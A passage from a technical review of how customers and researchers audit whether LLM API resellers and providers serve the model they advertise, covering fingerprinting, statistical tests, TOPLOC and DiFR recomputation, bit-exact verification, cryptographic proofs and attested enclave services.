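Lower scores show that an endpoint behaves differently, but not which model it runs. To find out, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its replies. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) report in *LLMmap* that they can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy by sending an endpoint as few as eight specially written questions.

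LLMmap turns the replies into a list of numbers, u, and compares it with a stored list, v, for each known model. The distance between them is

d(u, v) = √( Σ_i (u_i − v_i)² )

and the closest model is the answer. Suppose each list has only two numbers, with model A at (1, 2) and model B at (5, 5). An endpoint at (2, 3) is 1.4 from A and 3.6 from B, so it is probably A. An endpoint at (9, 1) is 8.1 from A and 5.7 from B, so the program names B, although the endpoint resembles neither.

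Eleven of the 24 resold endpoints (45.8 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but are marked "distant" in the table because their distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

| Model on sale | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
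| GPT-5 mini | correct, distant | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct, distant | correct | correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | correct | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | correct, distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Cost-cutting could explain some of these matches, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in place of GPT-4o mini, but not the four out of eleven that point to a larger or newer model than the customer ordered. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well, so these endpoints may have run a model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with altered instructions.

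The method's error rate is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones that they had built, and it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 percent of the time. But in *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that served exactly the claimed model, and it raised five false alarms. Among 24 honest endpoints, Zhang's rate would produce about one false alarm and Fang's would produce seven or eight. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result is a good reason not to read 45.8 percent as the rate of fraud. Zhang and colleagues also say that a mismatch does not establish the seller's intent.

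### Why a pass does not certify an endpoint

Zhang and colleagues also applied the distribution test that Gao and colleagues had used on Llama endpoints, this time with the official service as the reference. The test rejected a match in 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for reseller A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E. It missed 19 percent of the substitutions on the six endpoints the team had built.

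An endpoint can pass both the fingerprint and distribution tests and still serve customers badly. Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the right fingerprint, at the same average distance as the official service. It also passed the distribution test on AIME, although it scored 40 points lower than the official service on the same problems. The distribution test rejected it only on GPQA.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint at all three resellers, even though its MedQA score fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. A low limit on reply length could have the same effect, and a fingerprint would not reveal either change. The three services also agreed with Google's answers at almost identical rates, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent, so they may have shared a supplier or a fault, which a fingerprint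 would also not reveal.

A reseller can also change its supplier the day after a test, and a determined reseller can train a cheap model to imitate an expensive model's replies.

### How a reseller can hide a substitution

The resellers in that audit may not have tried to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues studied what happens when a provider does try, using open models so that they knew which model was running.

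The simplest hidden substitution is a quantized copy of the model, whose output is almost like the original's. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, no better than guessing, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had separated different models with about 98 percent accuracy. When asked what they were, models usually gave the right family and developer, but gave the right size or quantization less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them give the wrong family too.

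Benchmarks miss quantized copies because quantization lowers a model's score by less than the score varies between runs. Llama 3 70B averaged 88.4 percent on GSM8K and its 8-bit copy averaged 87.5, while the original's score varied by 1.6 points from run to run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.9-point gap at the 5 percent significance level, an auditor would need about 22,000 answers from each model, and GSM8K has only 1,319 problems. On GPQA, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2 percent against 29.6. A provider that doesn't disclose its sampling temperature can also blame a low score on that setting.

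A provider can make detection harder still by mixing, which means sending only some requests to the substitute. If a share s of the replies comes from a substitute Q and the rest from the real model P, the distance in the test of Gao and colleagues becomes

MMD(P, mixture) = s² · MMD(P, Q)

In the earlier example, where the real model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and the substitute 60 percent, the distance is 0.18. If the substitute handles only a fifth of requests, the endpoint answers "yes" 84 percent of the time, and the distance falls to 0.0072. That is 4 percent of the distance under full substitution, but the provider still gets 20 percent of the savings. In Cai and colleagues' simulations with 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-weight Llama models, the test did no better than chance when the substitute handled 20 percent of requests.

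The provider can also recognize the prompts in a fixed test, as Tencent's researchers pointed out too. To pass, it only has to compare each request with known benchmark questions and send any match to the real model.

Log-probabilities would expose many substitutions, but a provider can stop returning them. An auditor can't rely on matching the exact text of replies either. Cai and colleagues compared API replies to 100 chat prompts at temperature zero with the output of their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found no exact matches. They consider trusted hardware the most robust remedy, but a provider has to agree to install it.

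### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder to recognize. It sends ordinary chat prompts to the endpoint, each only once. The auditor needs a private copy of the model as a reference.

The auditor first scores the endpoint's reply by how surprising its tokens are to the reference. At each position, the reference orders the whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable token. The score is the average logarithm of the places that the reply's tokens take in this order:

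score = (1/L) Σ_i ln(place of token i)

where L is the number of tokens. If a three-token reply uses the reference's first choice twice and its fourth choice once, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46.

The reference then answers the same prompt many times, and the auditor scores those replies in the same way. Suppose ten reference replies score 0, 0, 0, 0.23, 0.23, 0.37, 0.46, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.69. Six are below the endpoint's 0.46 and two are equal to it. The auditor breaks ties with a random number U between 0 and 1, so with U = 0.5 the endpoint's rank is

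r = (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.7

A single rank is weak evidence, but over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, because each reply is then another draw from the same distribution. A substitute that often picks tokens to which the reference model gives low probability will have too many ranks near 1.

To measure how uneven the ranks are, the auditor sorts them and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

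ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i) )²

where n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.2, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.85 give ω² = 0.03, which is unremarkable. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. Chance alone produces a value above 0.45 less than 5 percent of the time, so the auditor would reject this endpoint.

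The real test uses 100 prompts and 100 reference replies to each, with at most 30 tokens per reply. The auditor pays for 100 requests and generates the 10,000 reference replies on its own hardware. Zhu and colleagues also gave the older MMD test 100 requests, as ten prompts sent ten times each. They varied the substituted share from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the detection rate over that range. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and a test that raised alarms at random 5 percent of the time would score 0.05.

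| Hidden change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

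The rank test is clearly better at finding hidden instructions and some 4-bit copies, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies. The rank test is also unaffected by some harmless differences. On a Mistral endpoint at Hugging Face, the MMD test raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21 percent, close to the rank test's 19 percent.

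Ordinary prompts make the audit harder for a provider to spot, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could send the real model any prompt on which the substitute's reply would look unusual.

### Closed models have no private reference

The rank test requires the model's weights, so an auditor cannot use it to check a reseller of GPT or Claude. The auditor has to use the developer's own service as the reference.

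Fang and colleagues test resold models with questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly. If the official model always gives the same wrong year for a minor treaty, the resold one should too. The official Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from its earlier ones 4.3 percent of the time, while those from two resellers' versions differed from them 19.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. The method flagged seven of 28 endpoints across six platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, and auditors can generate new questions to keep resellers from learning to recognize them.

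Other tests ask for trivial choices, because models strongly favor certain answers even when asked to choose at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers from 165 models. With the full set of prompts and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, each was 7.3 percent. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, for less than five cents per audit. In simulations, their method also estimated the share of requests that went to a substitute model, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when the true share was half.

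These tests can also flag a reseller that serves the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only its instructions or decoding settings. Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often triggered a flag for some models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish different settings from partial substitution. Different settings tend to shift all the replies, whereas partial substitution adds some replies that look odd for the claimed model.

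In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices and two of the ten that did not. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy, but they tested only 24 endpoints from three sellers, too few to rule one out. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on seven platforms and flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive ones. A low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, but paying more does not guarantee getting the advertised model.

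Passing the test was again weak evidence that a reseller served the model it advertised. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a reseller that answered a quarter of Astra requests with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna escaped detection 96 percent of the time. Billing records also looked suspicious. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers counted more than 4,400. The resellers may have added a long hidden instruction or overstated the count, and the customer cannot tell which.

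Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later with fresh official answers. Seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag. One reseller's Astra matched the official service in the first round, but in the second it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, as if some requests were reaching an older model. But the official Astra's accuracy also varied between collections, from 95.2 to 99.2 percent, and the researchers did not measure how often the official service would fail a test against itself.

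An honest reseller can also fail the audit because the developer has changed the official service since the auditor collected the reference answers. Collecting new ones on the day of the audit mostly solves this, but it requires access to the official service. Many customers of shadow APIs turned to resellers because they could not get that access.

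## Recomputing a provider's answers within an error margin: TOPLOC and DiFR

The text-based tests of resellers missed most 8-bit copies. A verifier who holds the model's weights can run a more sensitive test, especially if the provider cooperates. The verifier runs a prompt and the provider's finished reply through the declared model to check whether that model could have produced the reply. Because rounding varies between chips and between batches, the verifier has to accept small deviations. TOPLOC, published in 2025, compares some of the numbers computed inside the model. DiFR, published later that year, mainly compares the tokens.

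Checking a reply is faster than writing it, for the same reason that speculative decoding saves time. A provider needs about 500 passes through the model to write 500 tokens, while the verifier can process all 500 in a single prefill pass. The speedup is less than 500-fold, partly because a busy server generates tokens for many requests each time it reads the weights from memory. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues put the usual gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model that the company Prime Intellect trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation.

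### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, mostly at Prime Intellect, 2025) has the provider save a small fingerprint of each run. For every token, a model computes a last hidden state, the list of activations from which it derives the logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest numbers for every 32nd new token, plus one set for the prompt.

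Large activations are the most stable. A small one is often what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel, so rounding can change it completely. TOPLOC compares the activations from generation and checking at the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies. The exponent, which is the power of two that sets a number's size, matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

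A plain list of 128 positions and values would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as input and the value as output. Suppose there are only three points: positions 1, 2 and 4 have the values 3, 5 and 2. If only remainders after division by 11 count, this polynomial fits them:

P(x) = 8x² + 6 (mod 11)

P(1) is 14, P(2) is 38 and P(4) is 134, which leave remainders of 3, 5 and 2 when divided by 11. The provider sends only the coefficients 8, 0 and 6. The real fingerprint has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, plus two bytes for the number used to shorten the positions, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

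The verifier then runs its own pass, finds the 128 largest activations and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. If a position is among the 128 largest in both runs, the polynomial returns the provider's value for it. At any other position it returns an arbitrary number. In the example, position 3 gives 1 regardless of the activation there.

In bfloat16, a number has the form ±2^e × (1 + m/128), where m is a whole number from 0 to 127. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents e differ. Where the exponents agree, it takes the difference between the two values of m. The reply passes if at most 38 exponents differ, the mean difference in m is at most 10, and the median is at most 8. A difference of 10 is 4 to 8 percent of the activation's value.

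The table shows the number of exponents that differed, in the worst case for honest runs and in the best case for altered ones.

| Difference between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type (A100 or 4090) and number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Attention kernel | at most 28 |
| TOPLOC's limit | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the subject of poverty | at least 74 |
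| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, partly because the researchers chose the limits after studying the same error statistics. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, so a somewhat different limit would have worked too.

Changes in precision are harder to detect. A 32-bit verifier always rejected replies computed in bfloat16, but a bfloat16 verifier accepted replies computed in 32 bits. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin for 8-bit floating-point inference, and think a reliable check may require the provider and verifier to use the same hardware and attention kernel. They did not test compressed KV caches.

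TOPLOC also has a more serious gap. A provider can write the reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text once through the expensive one, and save the fingerprint from that run. The fingerprint is valid even though the expensive model chose none of the words. This saves the provider money, as it does the verifier, because one prefill pass costs less than generation. The same trick would hide a relaxed acceptance rule in speculative decoding.

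### DiFR: repeating the random draw

DiFR closes this gap by checking how the server chose each token. If the verifier knows the server's random seed, it can repeat the draw and see which token the declared model would have chosen.

vLLM and many other serving programs sample with the Gumbel-max method. The server draws a random number g_i for every token i, adds it to the token's logit z_i after multiplying by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest score:

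score_i = z_i + T · g_i

The numbers g_i follow the Gumbel distribution, so the probability of selecting each token is exactly its softmax probability. Once the seed fixes every g_i, only the logits can change the result.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.01 and 1.49 on the verifier's computer, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. Adding these to the logits gives scores of 2.31 and 2.59, so the second token wins. An honest provider with logits of 2.00 and 1.50 picks the same token. A quantized copy with logits of 2.4 and 1.4 gets scores of 2.7 and 2.5 and picks the first. The verifier then records the margin by which its own choice beats the provider's under the verifier's scores, which is 2.59 − 2.31 = 0.28. If the tokens match, the margin is zero. If the verifier's top-p or top-k limit excludes the provider's token, the margin would be infinite, so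 the method caps it.

The verifier averages many margins because a single one is weak evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's token matched the provider's 99 percent of the time for honest runs and 92 percent of the time for runs with 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76 percent of tokens matched, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered model scores worse than an honest batch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several GPU set-ups. The second figure in each cell covers only cut-offs that would flag fewer than 1 percent of honest batches, and 0.5 is again guessing.

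| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.50 |

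Detecting 4-bit weights takes a few hundred tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache takes several thousand. At a few dollars per million tokens, 10,000 tokens cost a few cents. The average margin did not reveal the small temperature change in this mixed group, but it revealed the change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and verifier used the same GPUs and software.

The researchers also simulated a sampling bug, citing one that had made Claude's servers drop the most likely token. One of the researchers, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic. For 1 percent of tokens, the simulated server ignored the probabilities and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. The average margin did not reveal this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B because the other 99 percent of tokens were normal. A score that counted only the largest margins detected it with 10,000 tokens.

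Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how unlikely the provider's tokens are under the declared model. Detecting quantization this way takes about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as the seed-based check, and a provider can evade it. A 4-bit copy's tokens are slightly less likely on average, but the provider can lower the temperature until the average matches. In the researchers' test, this reduced detection nearly to chance, while the seed-based check still worked.

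Both sides must also turn the seed into tokens in the same way. An older method, inverse-CDF sampling, places the tokens side by side on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a width equal to its probability, and picks the one at a random point. A small error in one token's width shifts every token after it. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compared this method with Gumbel-max at positions where the choice was really random. With Gumbel-max, two honest programs disagreed on 1.55 percent of tokens, and 8-bit weights raised this to 3.88 percent. With the older method, the honest programs already disagreed on 3.73 percent, so a limit set for one method would not work for the other.

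Speculative decoding complicates the check because the server also uses random numbers to accept or reject draft tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or a bonus token, so that the verifier can run both the draft model and the main model and repeat each decision. They have not tested this.

DiFR also proposes an alternative to TOPLOC called Activation-DiFR, which uses a random projection to compress the activations into a few numbers and measures the distance between the provider's numbers and the verifier's. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. To detect an 8-bit cache with the same AUC when the provider had A100 chips and the verifier H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. A dishonest provider would have to run the correct model to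 produce valid numbers, as the paper argues, but as with TOPLOC, it could still generate the text with a less expensive model first and use the correct model only for the final pass.

### Five Llama providers in November 2025

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so a customer can use DiFR on an open-weight model without a seed or any help from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and compared about 500,000 tokens per company with their own 16-bit copy of the model.

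Groq's endpoint for this model had failed the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, but it now scored between the 16-bit copy and one with an 8-bit cache. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit copy and scored close to one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. As in the 2024 audit, a difference from the reference did not prove lower quality.

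A dishonest provider could also recognize audits run at temperature zero, and serve the real model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. Auditors can check ordinary traffic only if the provider accepts seeds and either discloses its sampling code or uses public code such as vLLM's.

### The limit defines "the same model"

Any check with an error margin needs a limit, and everything inside the limit counts as the same model. The exact-match rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how hard it can be to choose that limit. The verifier ran vLLM on one H200 chip and shared its seed with the provider, except in the last row.

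| Provider's set-up | Honest? | Tokens that matched |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 | yes | 100% |
| vLLM, four H200s or four A100s | yes | 98% |
| vLLM, one A100 | yes | 97% |
| 8-bit weights | no | 97% |
| 8-bit KV cache | no | 96% |
| Hugging Face software, one H200 | yes | 95% |
| 4-bit weights | no | 93% |
| Wrong seed | no | 85% |

A limit of 94 percent accepts all the honest set-ups, but also the 8-bit weights and the 8-bit cache. A limit of 97.5 percent rejects both, but it also rejects the honest provider using one A100 and the one using Hugging Face's software. No limit on this measure separates the honest set-ups from the others. The margins that DiFR normally uses carry more information, but the honest Hugging Face run still had a larger average margin than either 8-bit version.

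Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group because those runs deviated about as much as an 8-bit cache does, which they considered too much to tolerate. They acknowledge that this choice is up to the user, and a buyer who wants a low price might reasonably draw the line elsewhere. But the choice has to come before the audit, since it decides whether a provider running Hugging Face's software counts as honest.

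The researchers also suggest a simpler way to set the limit. The verifier quantizes the KV cache of its own copy of the model, measures the resulting deviation, and accepts any smaller deviation. A provider that knew this limit could use an 8-bit cache to save memory while staying at the edge of what the verifier accepts.

Other methods set the error limit using errors measured in honest runs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets it at twice the largest such error. This makes false alarms unlikely, but changes that keep the error within that limit can go undetected. *TAO* (2025) gives every operation in the model its own limit, based on both rounding theory and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute down to one operation and check only that. Separate limits make it harder for a provider to hide a large error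 in one operation behind small errors in others.

### Reproducing every bit

A verifier who could reproduce the provider's rounding exactly would not need an error margin. Batch-invariant kernels make this possible but run more slowly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the provider can keep its fast kernels if it records enough about each run.

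The list has five items: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at every pass. The first four rarely change, and the batch size is one number per pass. A server that mixes prompts and replies in one pass must record a little more. With these conditions fixed, unmodified vLLM gave bit-identical results in repeated runs, even on different physical chips of the same type. Changing the CUDA version from 11.8 to 12.1 altered internal activations by 1 to 5 percent.

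The verifier does not need the same chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on the attention part of Qwen3 4B with 4,000 tokens, none of 71 million intermediate numbers differed from the GPU's. Because rounding errors depend on the chip, the software and often the batch size, the verifier can use them as evidence of whether the provider used the setup it claims.

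Some quantized models cannot be reproduced exactly from any record, because their kernels add numbers in whatever order the parallel parts finish. In one set of long-context tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 4-bit weights, was the only model that behaved this way. Exact checking also takes more compute than a TOPLOC check. Generation and prefill round differently, so the verifier has to repeat the provider's steps instead of processing the finished text in a single pass.

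The verifier can recompute less by checking a random sample of records. If a provider misreports 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many records there are.

Other projects in 2026 standardize the provider's set-up instead of recording it. *EigenAI* (2026) requires bit-identical results so that independent parties can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are identical. *BlockLock* (2026) claims bit-identical results regardless of the other requests in the batch, but only within one fixed deployment. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports kernels whose results match bit for bit on A100, L40S and H100 chips, though only for the model's linear layers. A market where providers use different chips and their own kernels will need error margins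 for some time.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also attach a cryptographic proof, which lets anyone confirm, without rerunning the model, that the committed weights produced a reply. These proofs have quickly become faster to produce but are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the earlier system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one inference with Llama 2 7B. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and the proof is about 141 megabytes. It covers a whole-number version of the model, because such proofs cannot easily handle floating-point rounding. This version's most probable token matches the 16-bit model's at only 86.3 percent of positions, so a provider has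 to serve the whole-number version for the proof to describe what the customer received. Anthropic's FlashProve also hides the weights, and has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as prefill.

Song proposes to prove the ordinary floating-point run instead, by checking random parts of it, which brings back the error margin. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the loose default because common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, alter nearly all of the computation.

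A provider could save money while staying within the limits on rounding. When a model reads a long text, most earlier tokens contribute very little to the next one, and dropping the least important ones changes the result by no more than rounding does. Song estimates that a provider who knew which tokens to drop could avoid 12 to 15 percent of Qwen3-4B's computation at 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 percent at 16,000 to 32,000.

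### What recomputation cannot check

TOPLOC and DiFR require the model's weights, so a customer of GPT or Claude cannot use them. The developer can, for example to check its own servers or a cloud partner's. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the full-precision model and later proves to outsiders how far the probabilities used to generate selected replies were from that model's. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead lets the customer recompute parts of the work inside protected hardware, again within a numerical tolerance. Both methods require the developer to take part. The developer must also disclose or commit to any hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, because nobody can recompute a reply from a prompt with missing text.

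A match shows that the reply follows from a particular sequence of tokens, but not that the sequence was right. When vLLM left the final markers off Kimi K2's prompts, the weights worked correctly on a broken prompt. A verifier who built the prompt with the same version of vLLM would have repeated the mistake and found perfect agreement. With the correct template, the verifier would have seen a large deviation but could have mistaken it for quantization. The verifier should therefore build the prompt from the customer's original messages, not use one that the provider supplies. Recomputation also misses faults that occur after the last token is generated, such as a parser discarding a tool call.

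The checks also cover only submitted replies. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But no number of checks will help if the provider chooses which replies to submit. Prime Intellect's system for INTELLECT-2 handles this by requiring fingerprints for all the work and choosing afterward which to check. It rewards computers that pass and penalizes those that fail. Commercial customers rarely have that much control. They can save their own requests and replies and check a random sample, but they can't see whether the provider treats other customers differently.

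## Attested inference services: what a hash of the weights and software covers

Customers who recompute a provider's answers need the weights, and they learn only about the replies they check. Some providers instead offer evidence about the server. They run the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short string that changes if any bit of the software changes. The processor signs the hash with a key built into the chip, and this signed statement is called an attestation. It usually also contains a random number the customer has just sent, which shows that the attestation is new, and a public key that lets the customer encrypt requests so that only this enclave can read them. The customer's software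 checks the signature and compares the hash with the value it expects.

Attestation addresses whether the files are the same, but measuring the quality of the answers requires other tests. Most of these services exist mainly for privacy. Apple, for example, designed *Private Cloud Compute* to give requests to its cloud models the protection that users expect from their own devices. Services therefore differ a good deal in how much they prove about the model.

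### How a hash taken at startup covers weights that load later

The processor measures what is present at startup, but a server reads the weights from disk afterward. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in enclaves, solves this with a tree of hashes. Its program Modelwrap packs the files of one model release into a read-only disk image and divides it into 4,096-byte blocks. It hashes each block to 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill another block. It then hashes those blocks in the same way until a single root hash remains.

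The image for gpt-oss-120b takes up 183 gigabytes, or about 45 million blocks. Four levels of hashing are enough, because 128⁴ is about 268 million. The tree increases the size of the image by

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

or 0.8 percent, which is also what Tinfoil measured.

The root hash goes into a configuration file, the manifest. As Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains, the hash of the manifest then goes into the kernel command line, which is text that the operating system receives at startup. The processor measures that text, so the processor's signature indirectly covers every byte of the weights. When the serving program reads a block of the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match the root hash, the read fails.

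Dm-verity checks the weights only when they are read from disk. After that, the customer relies on the measured software not to change them. A provider that wanted to secretly steer a model, as Anthropic planned to do with Claude Fable 5, would have to put the steering code in the measured software, where readers could find it if the code is public.

The signature can also be trusted only if the chip keeps its key secret. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that a valid attestation looks the same whether the server is in a data center or a basement. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel chips by tapping the connection to the memory, and an operator with such a key could sign a false measurement. Chip makers' guarantees don't cover attackers with physical access, but a dishonest provider may own the server and so have that access.

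### What four services measure

NEAR AI hashes a compose file, which lists the container images (software packages) that the server starts. Each image has its own hash, called a digest. NEAR AI advertises a "model hash" that verifies the exact model version, but its documented verification steps check only the compose file, the image digests and the hardware. These checks identify the weights only if an image contains them or the compose file specifies their hash.

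*Remote Attestation* describes a service from Cohere, which makes its own models. The measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the "inference workload", the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere does not list the weights separately.

Phala runs a gateway that passes requests to several providers, and its attestation report describes the gateway, not the server that runs the model. Customers get evidence about that server from a signed receipt for each reply. The receipt contains hashes of the exact request and response and points to a record of what the gateway verified. The record marks each claim as asserted, refuted or unknown. One possible claim is about where the weights came from, which Phala acknowledges is "not generally proven".

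| What the server loads | Tinfoil | NEAR AI | Cohere | Models behind Phala's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and their quantized format | Root hash in the manifest | Only if an image or the compose file pins them | Not listed separately | Not generally proven |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Same root hash | Only if an image or the compose file pins them | Not listed separately | Not listed |
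| Serving engine | Image digest | Image digest | Part of the measured workload | Depends on the provider |
| Launch options | In the manifest | If the compose file contains them | Probably in the container policy | Depends on the provider |
| GPU | Check at startup that it is in confidential mode | NVIDIA attestation | Firmware and driver | Depends on the provider |

Phala's *TCB and Claims* warns that a valid GPU attestation does not by itself prove which weights or serving software ran. According to Phala's *Attestation report*, one address in its API used to return the attestation of the model's server and now returns the gateway's. Older client programs may therefore check the wrong machine.

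### A manifest for gpt-oss-120b

The manifest below follows the format in Tinfoil's *Model weights*, but its hashes are invented and shortened. Some launch options come from a sample deployment for running OpenAI's gpt-oss evaluations. The draft model was added to show where speculative decoding would appear.

```yaml
cvm-version: "1.0"
gpus: 1
models:
  - name: "gpt-oss-120b"
    repo: "openai/gpt-oss-120b@b5c9…"
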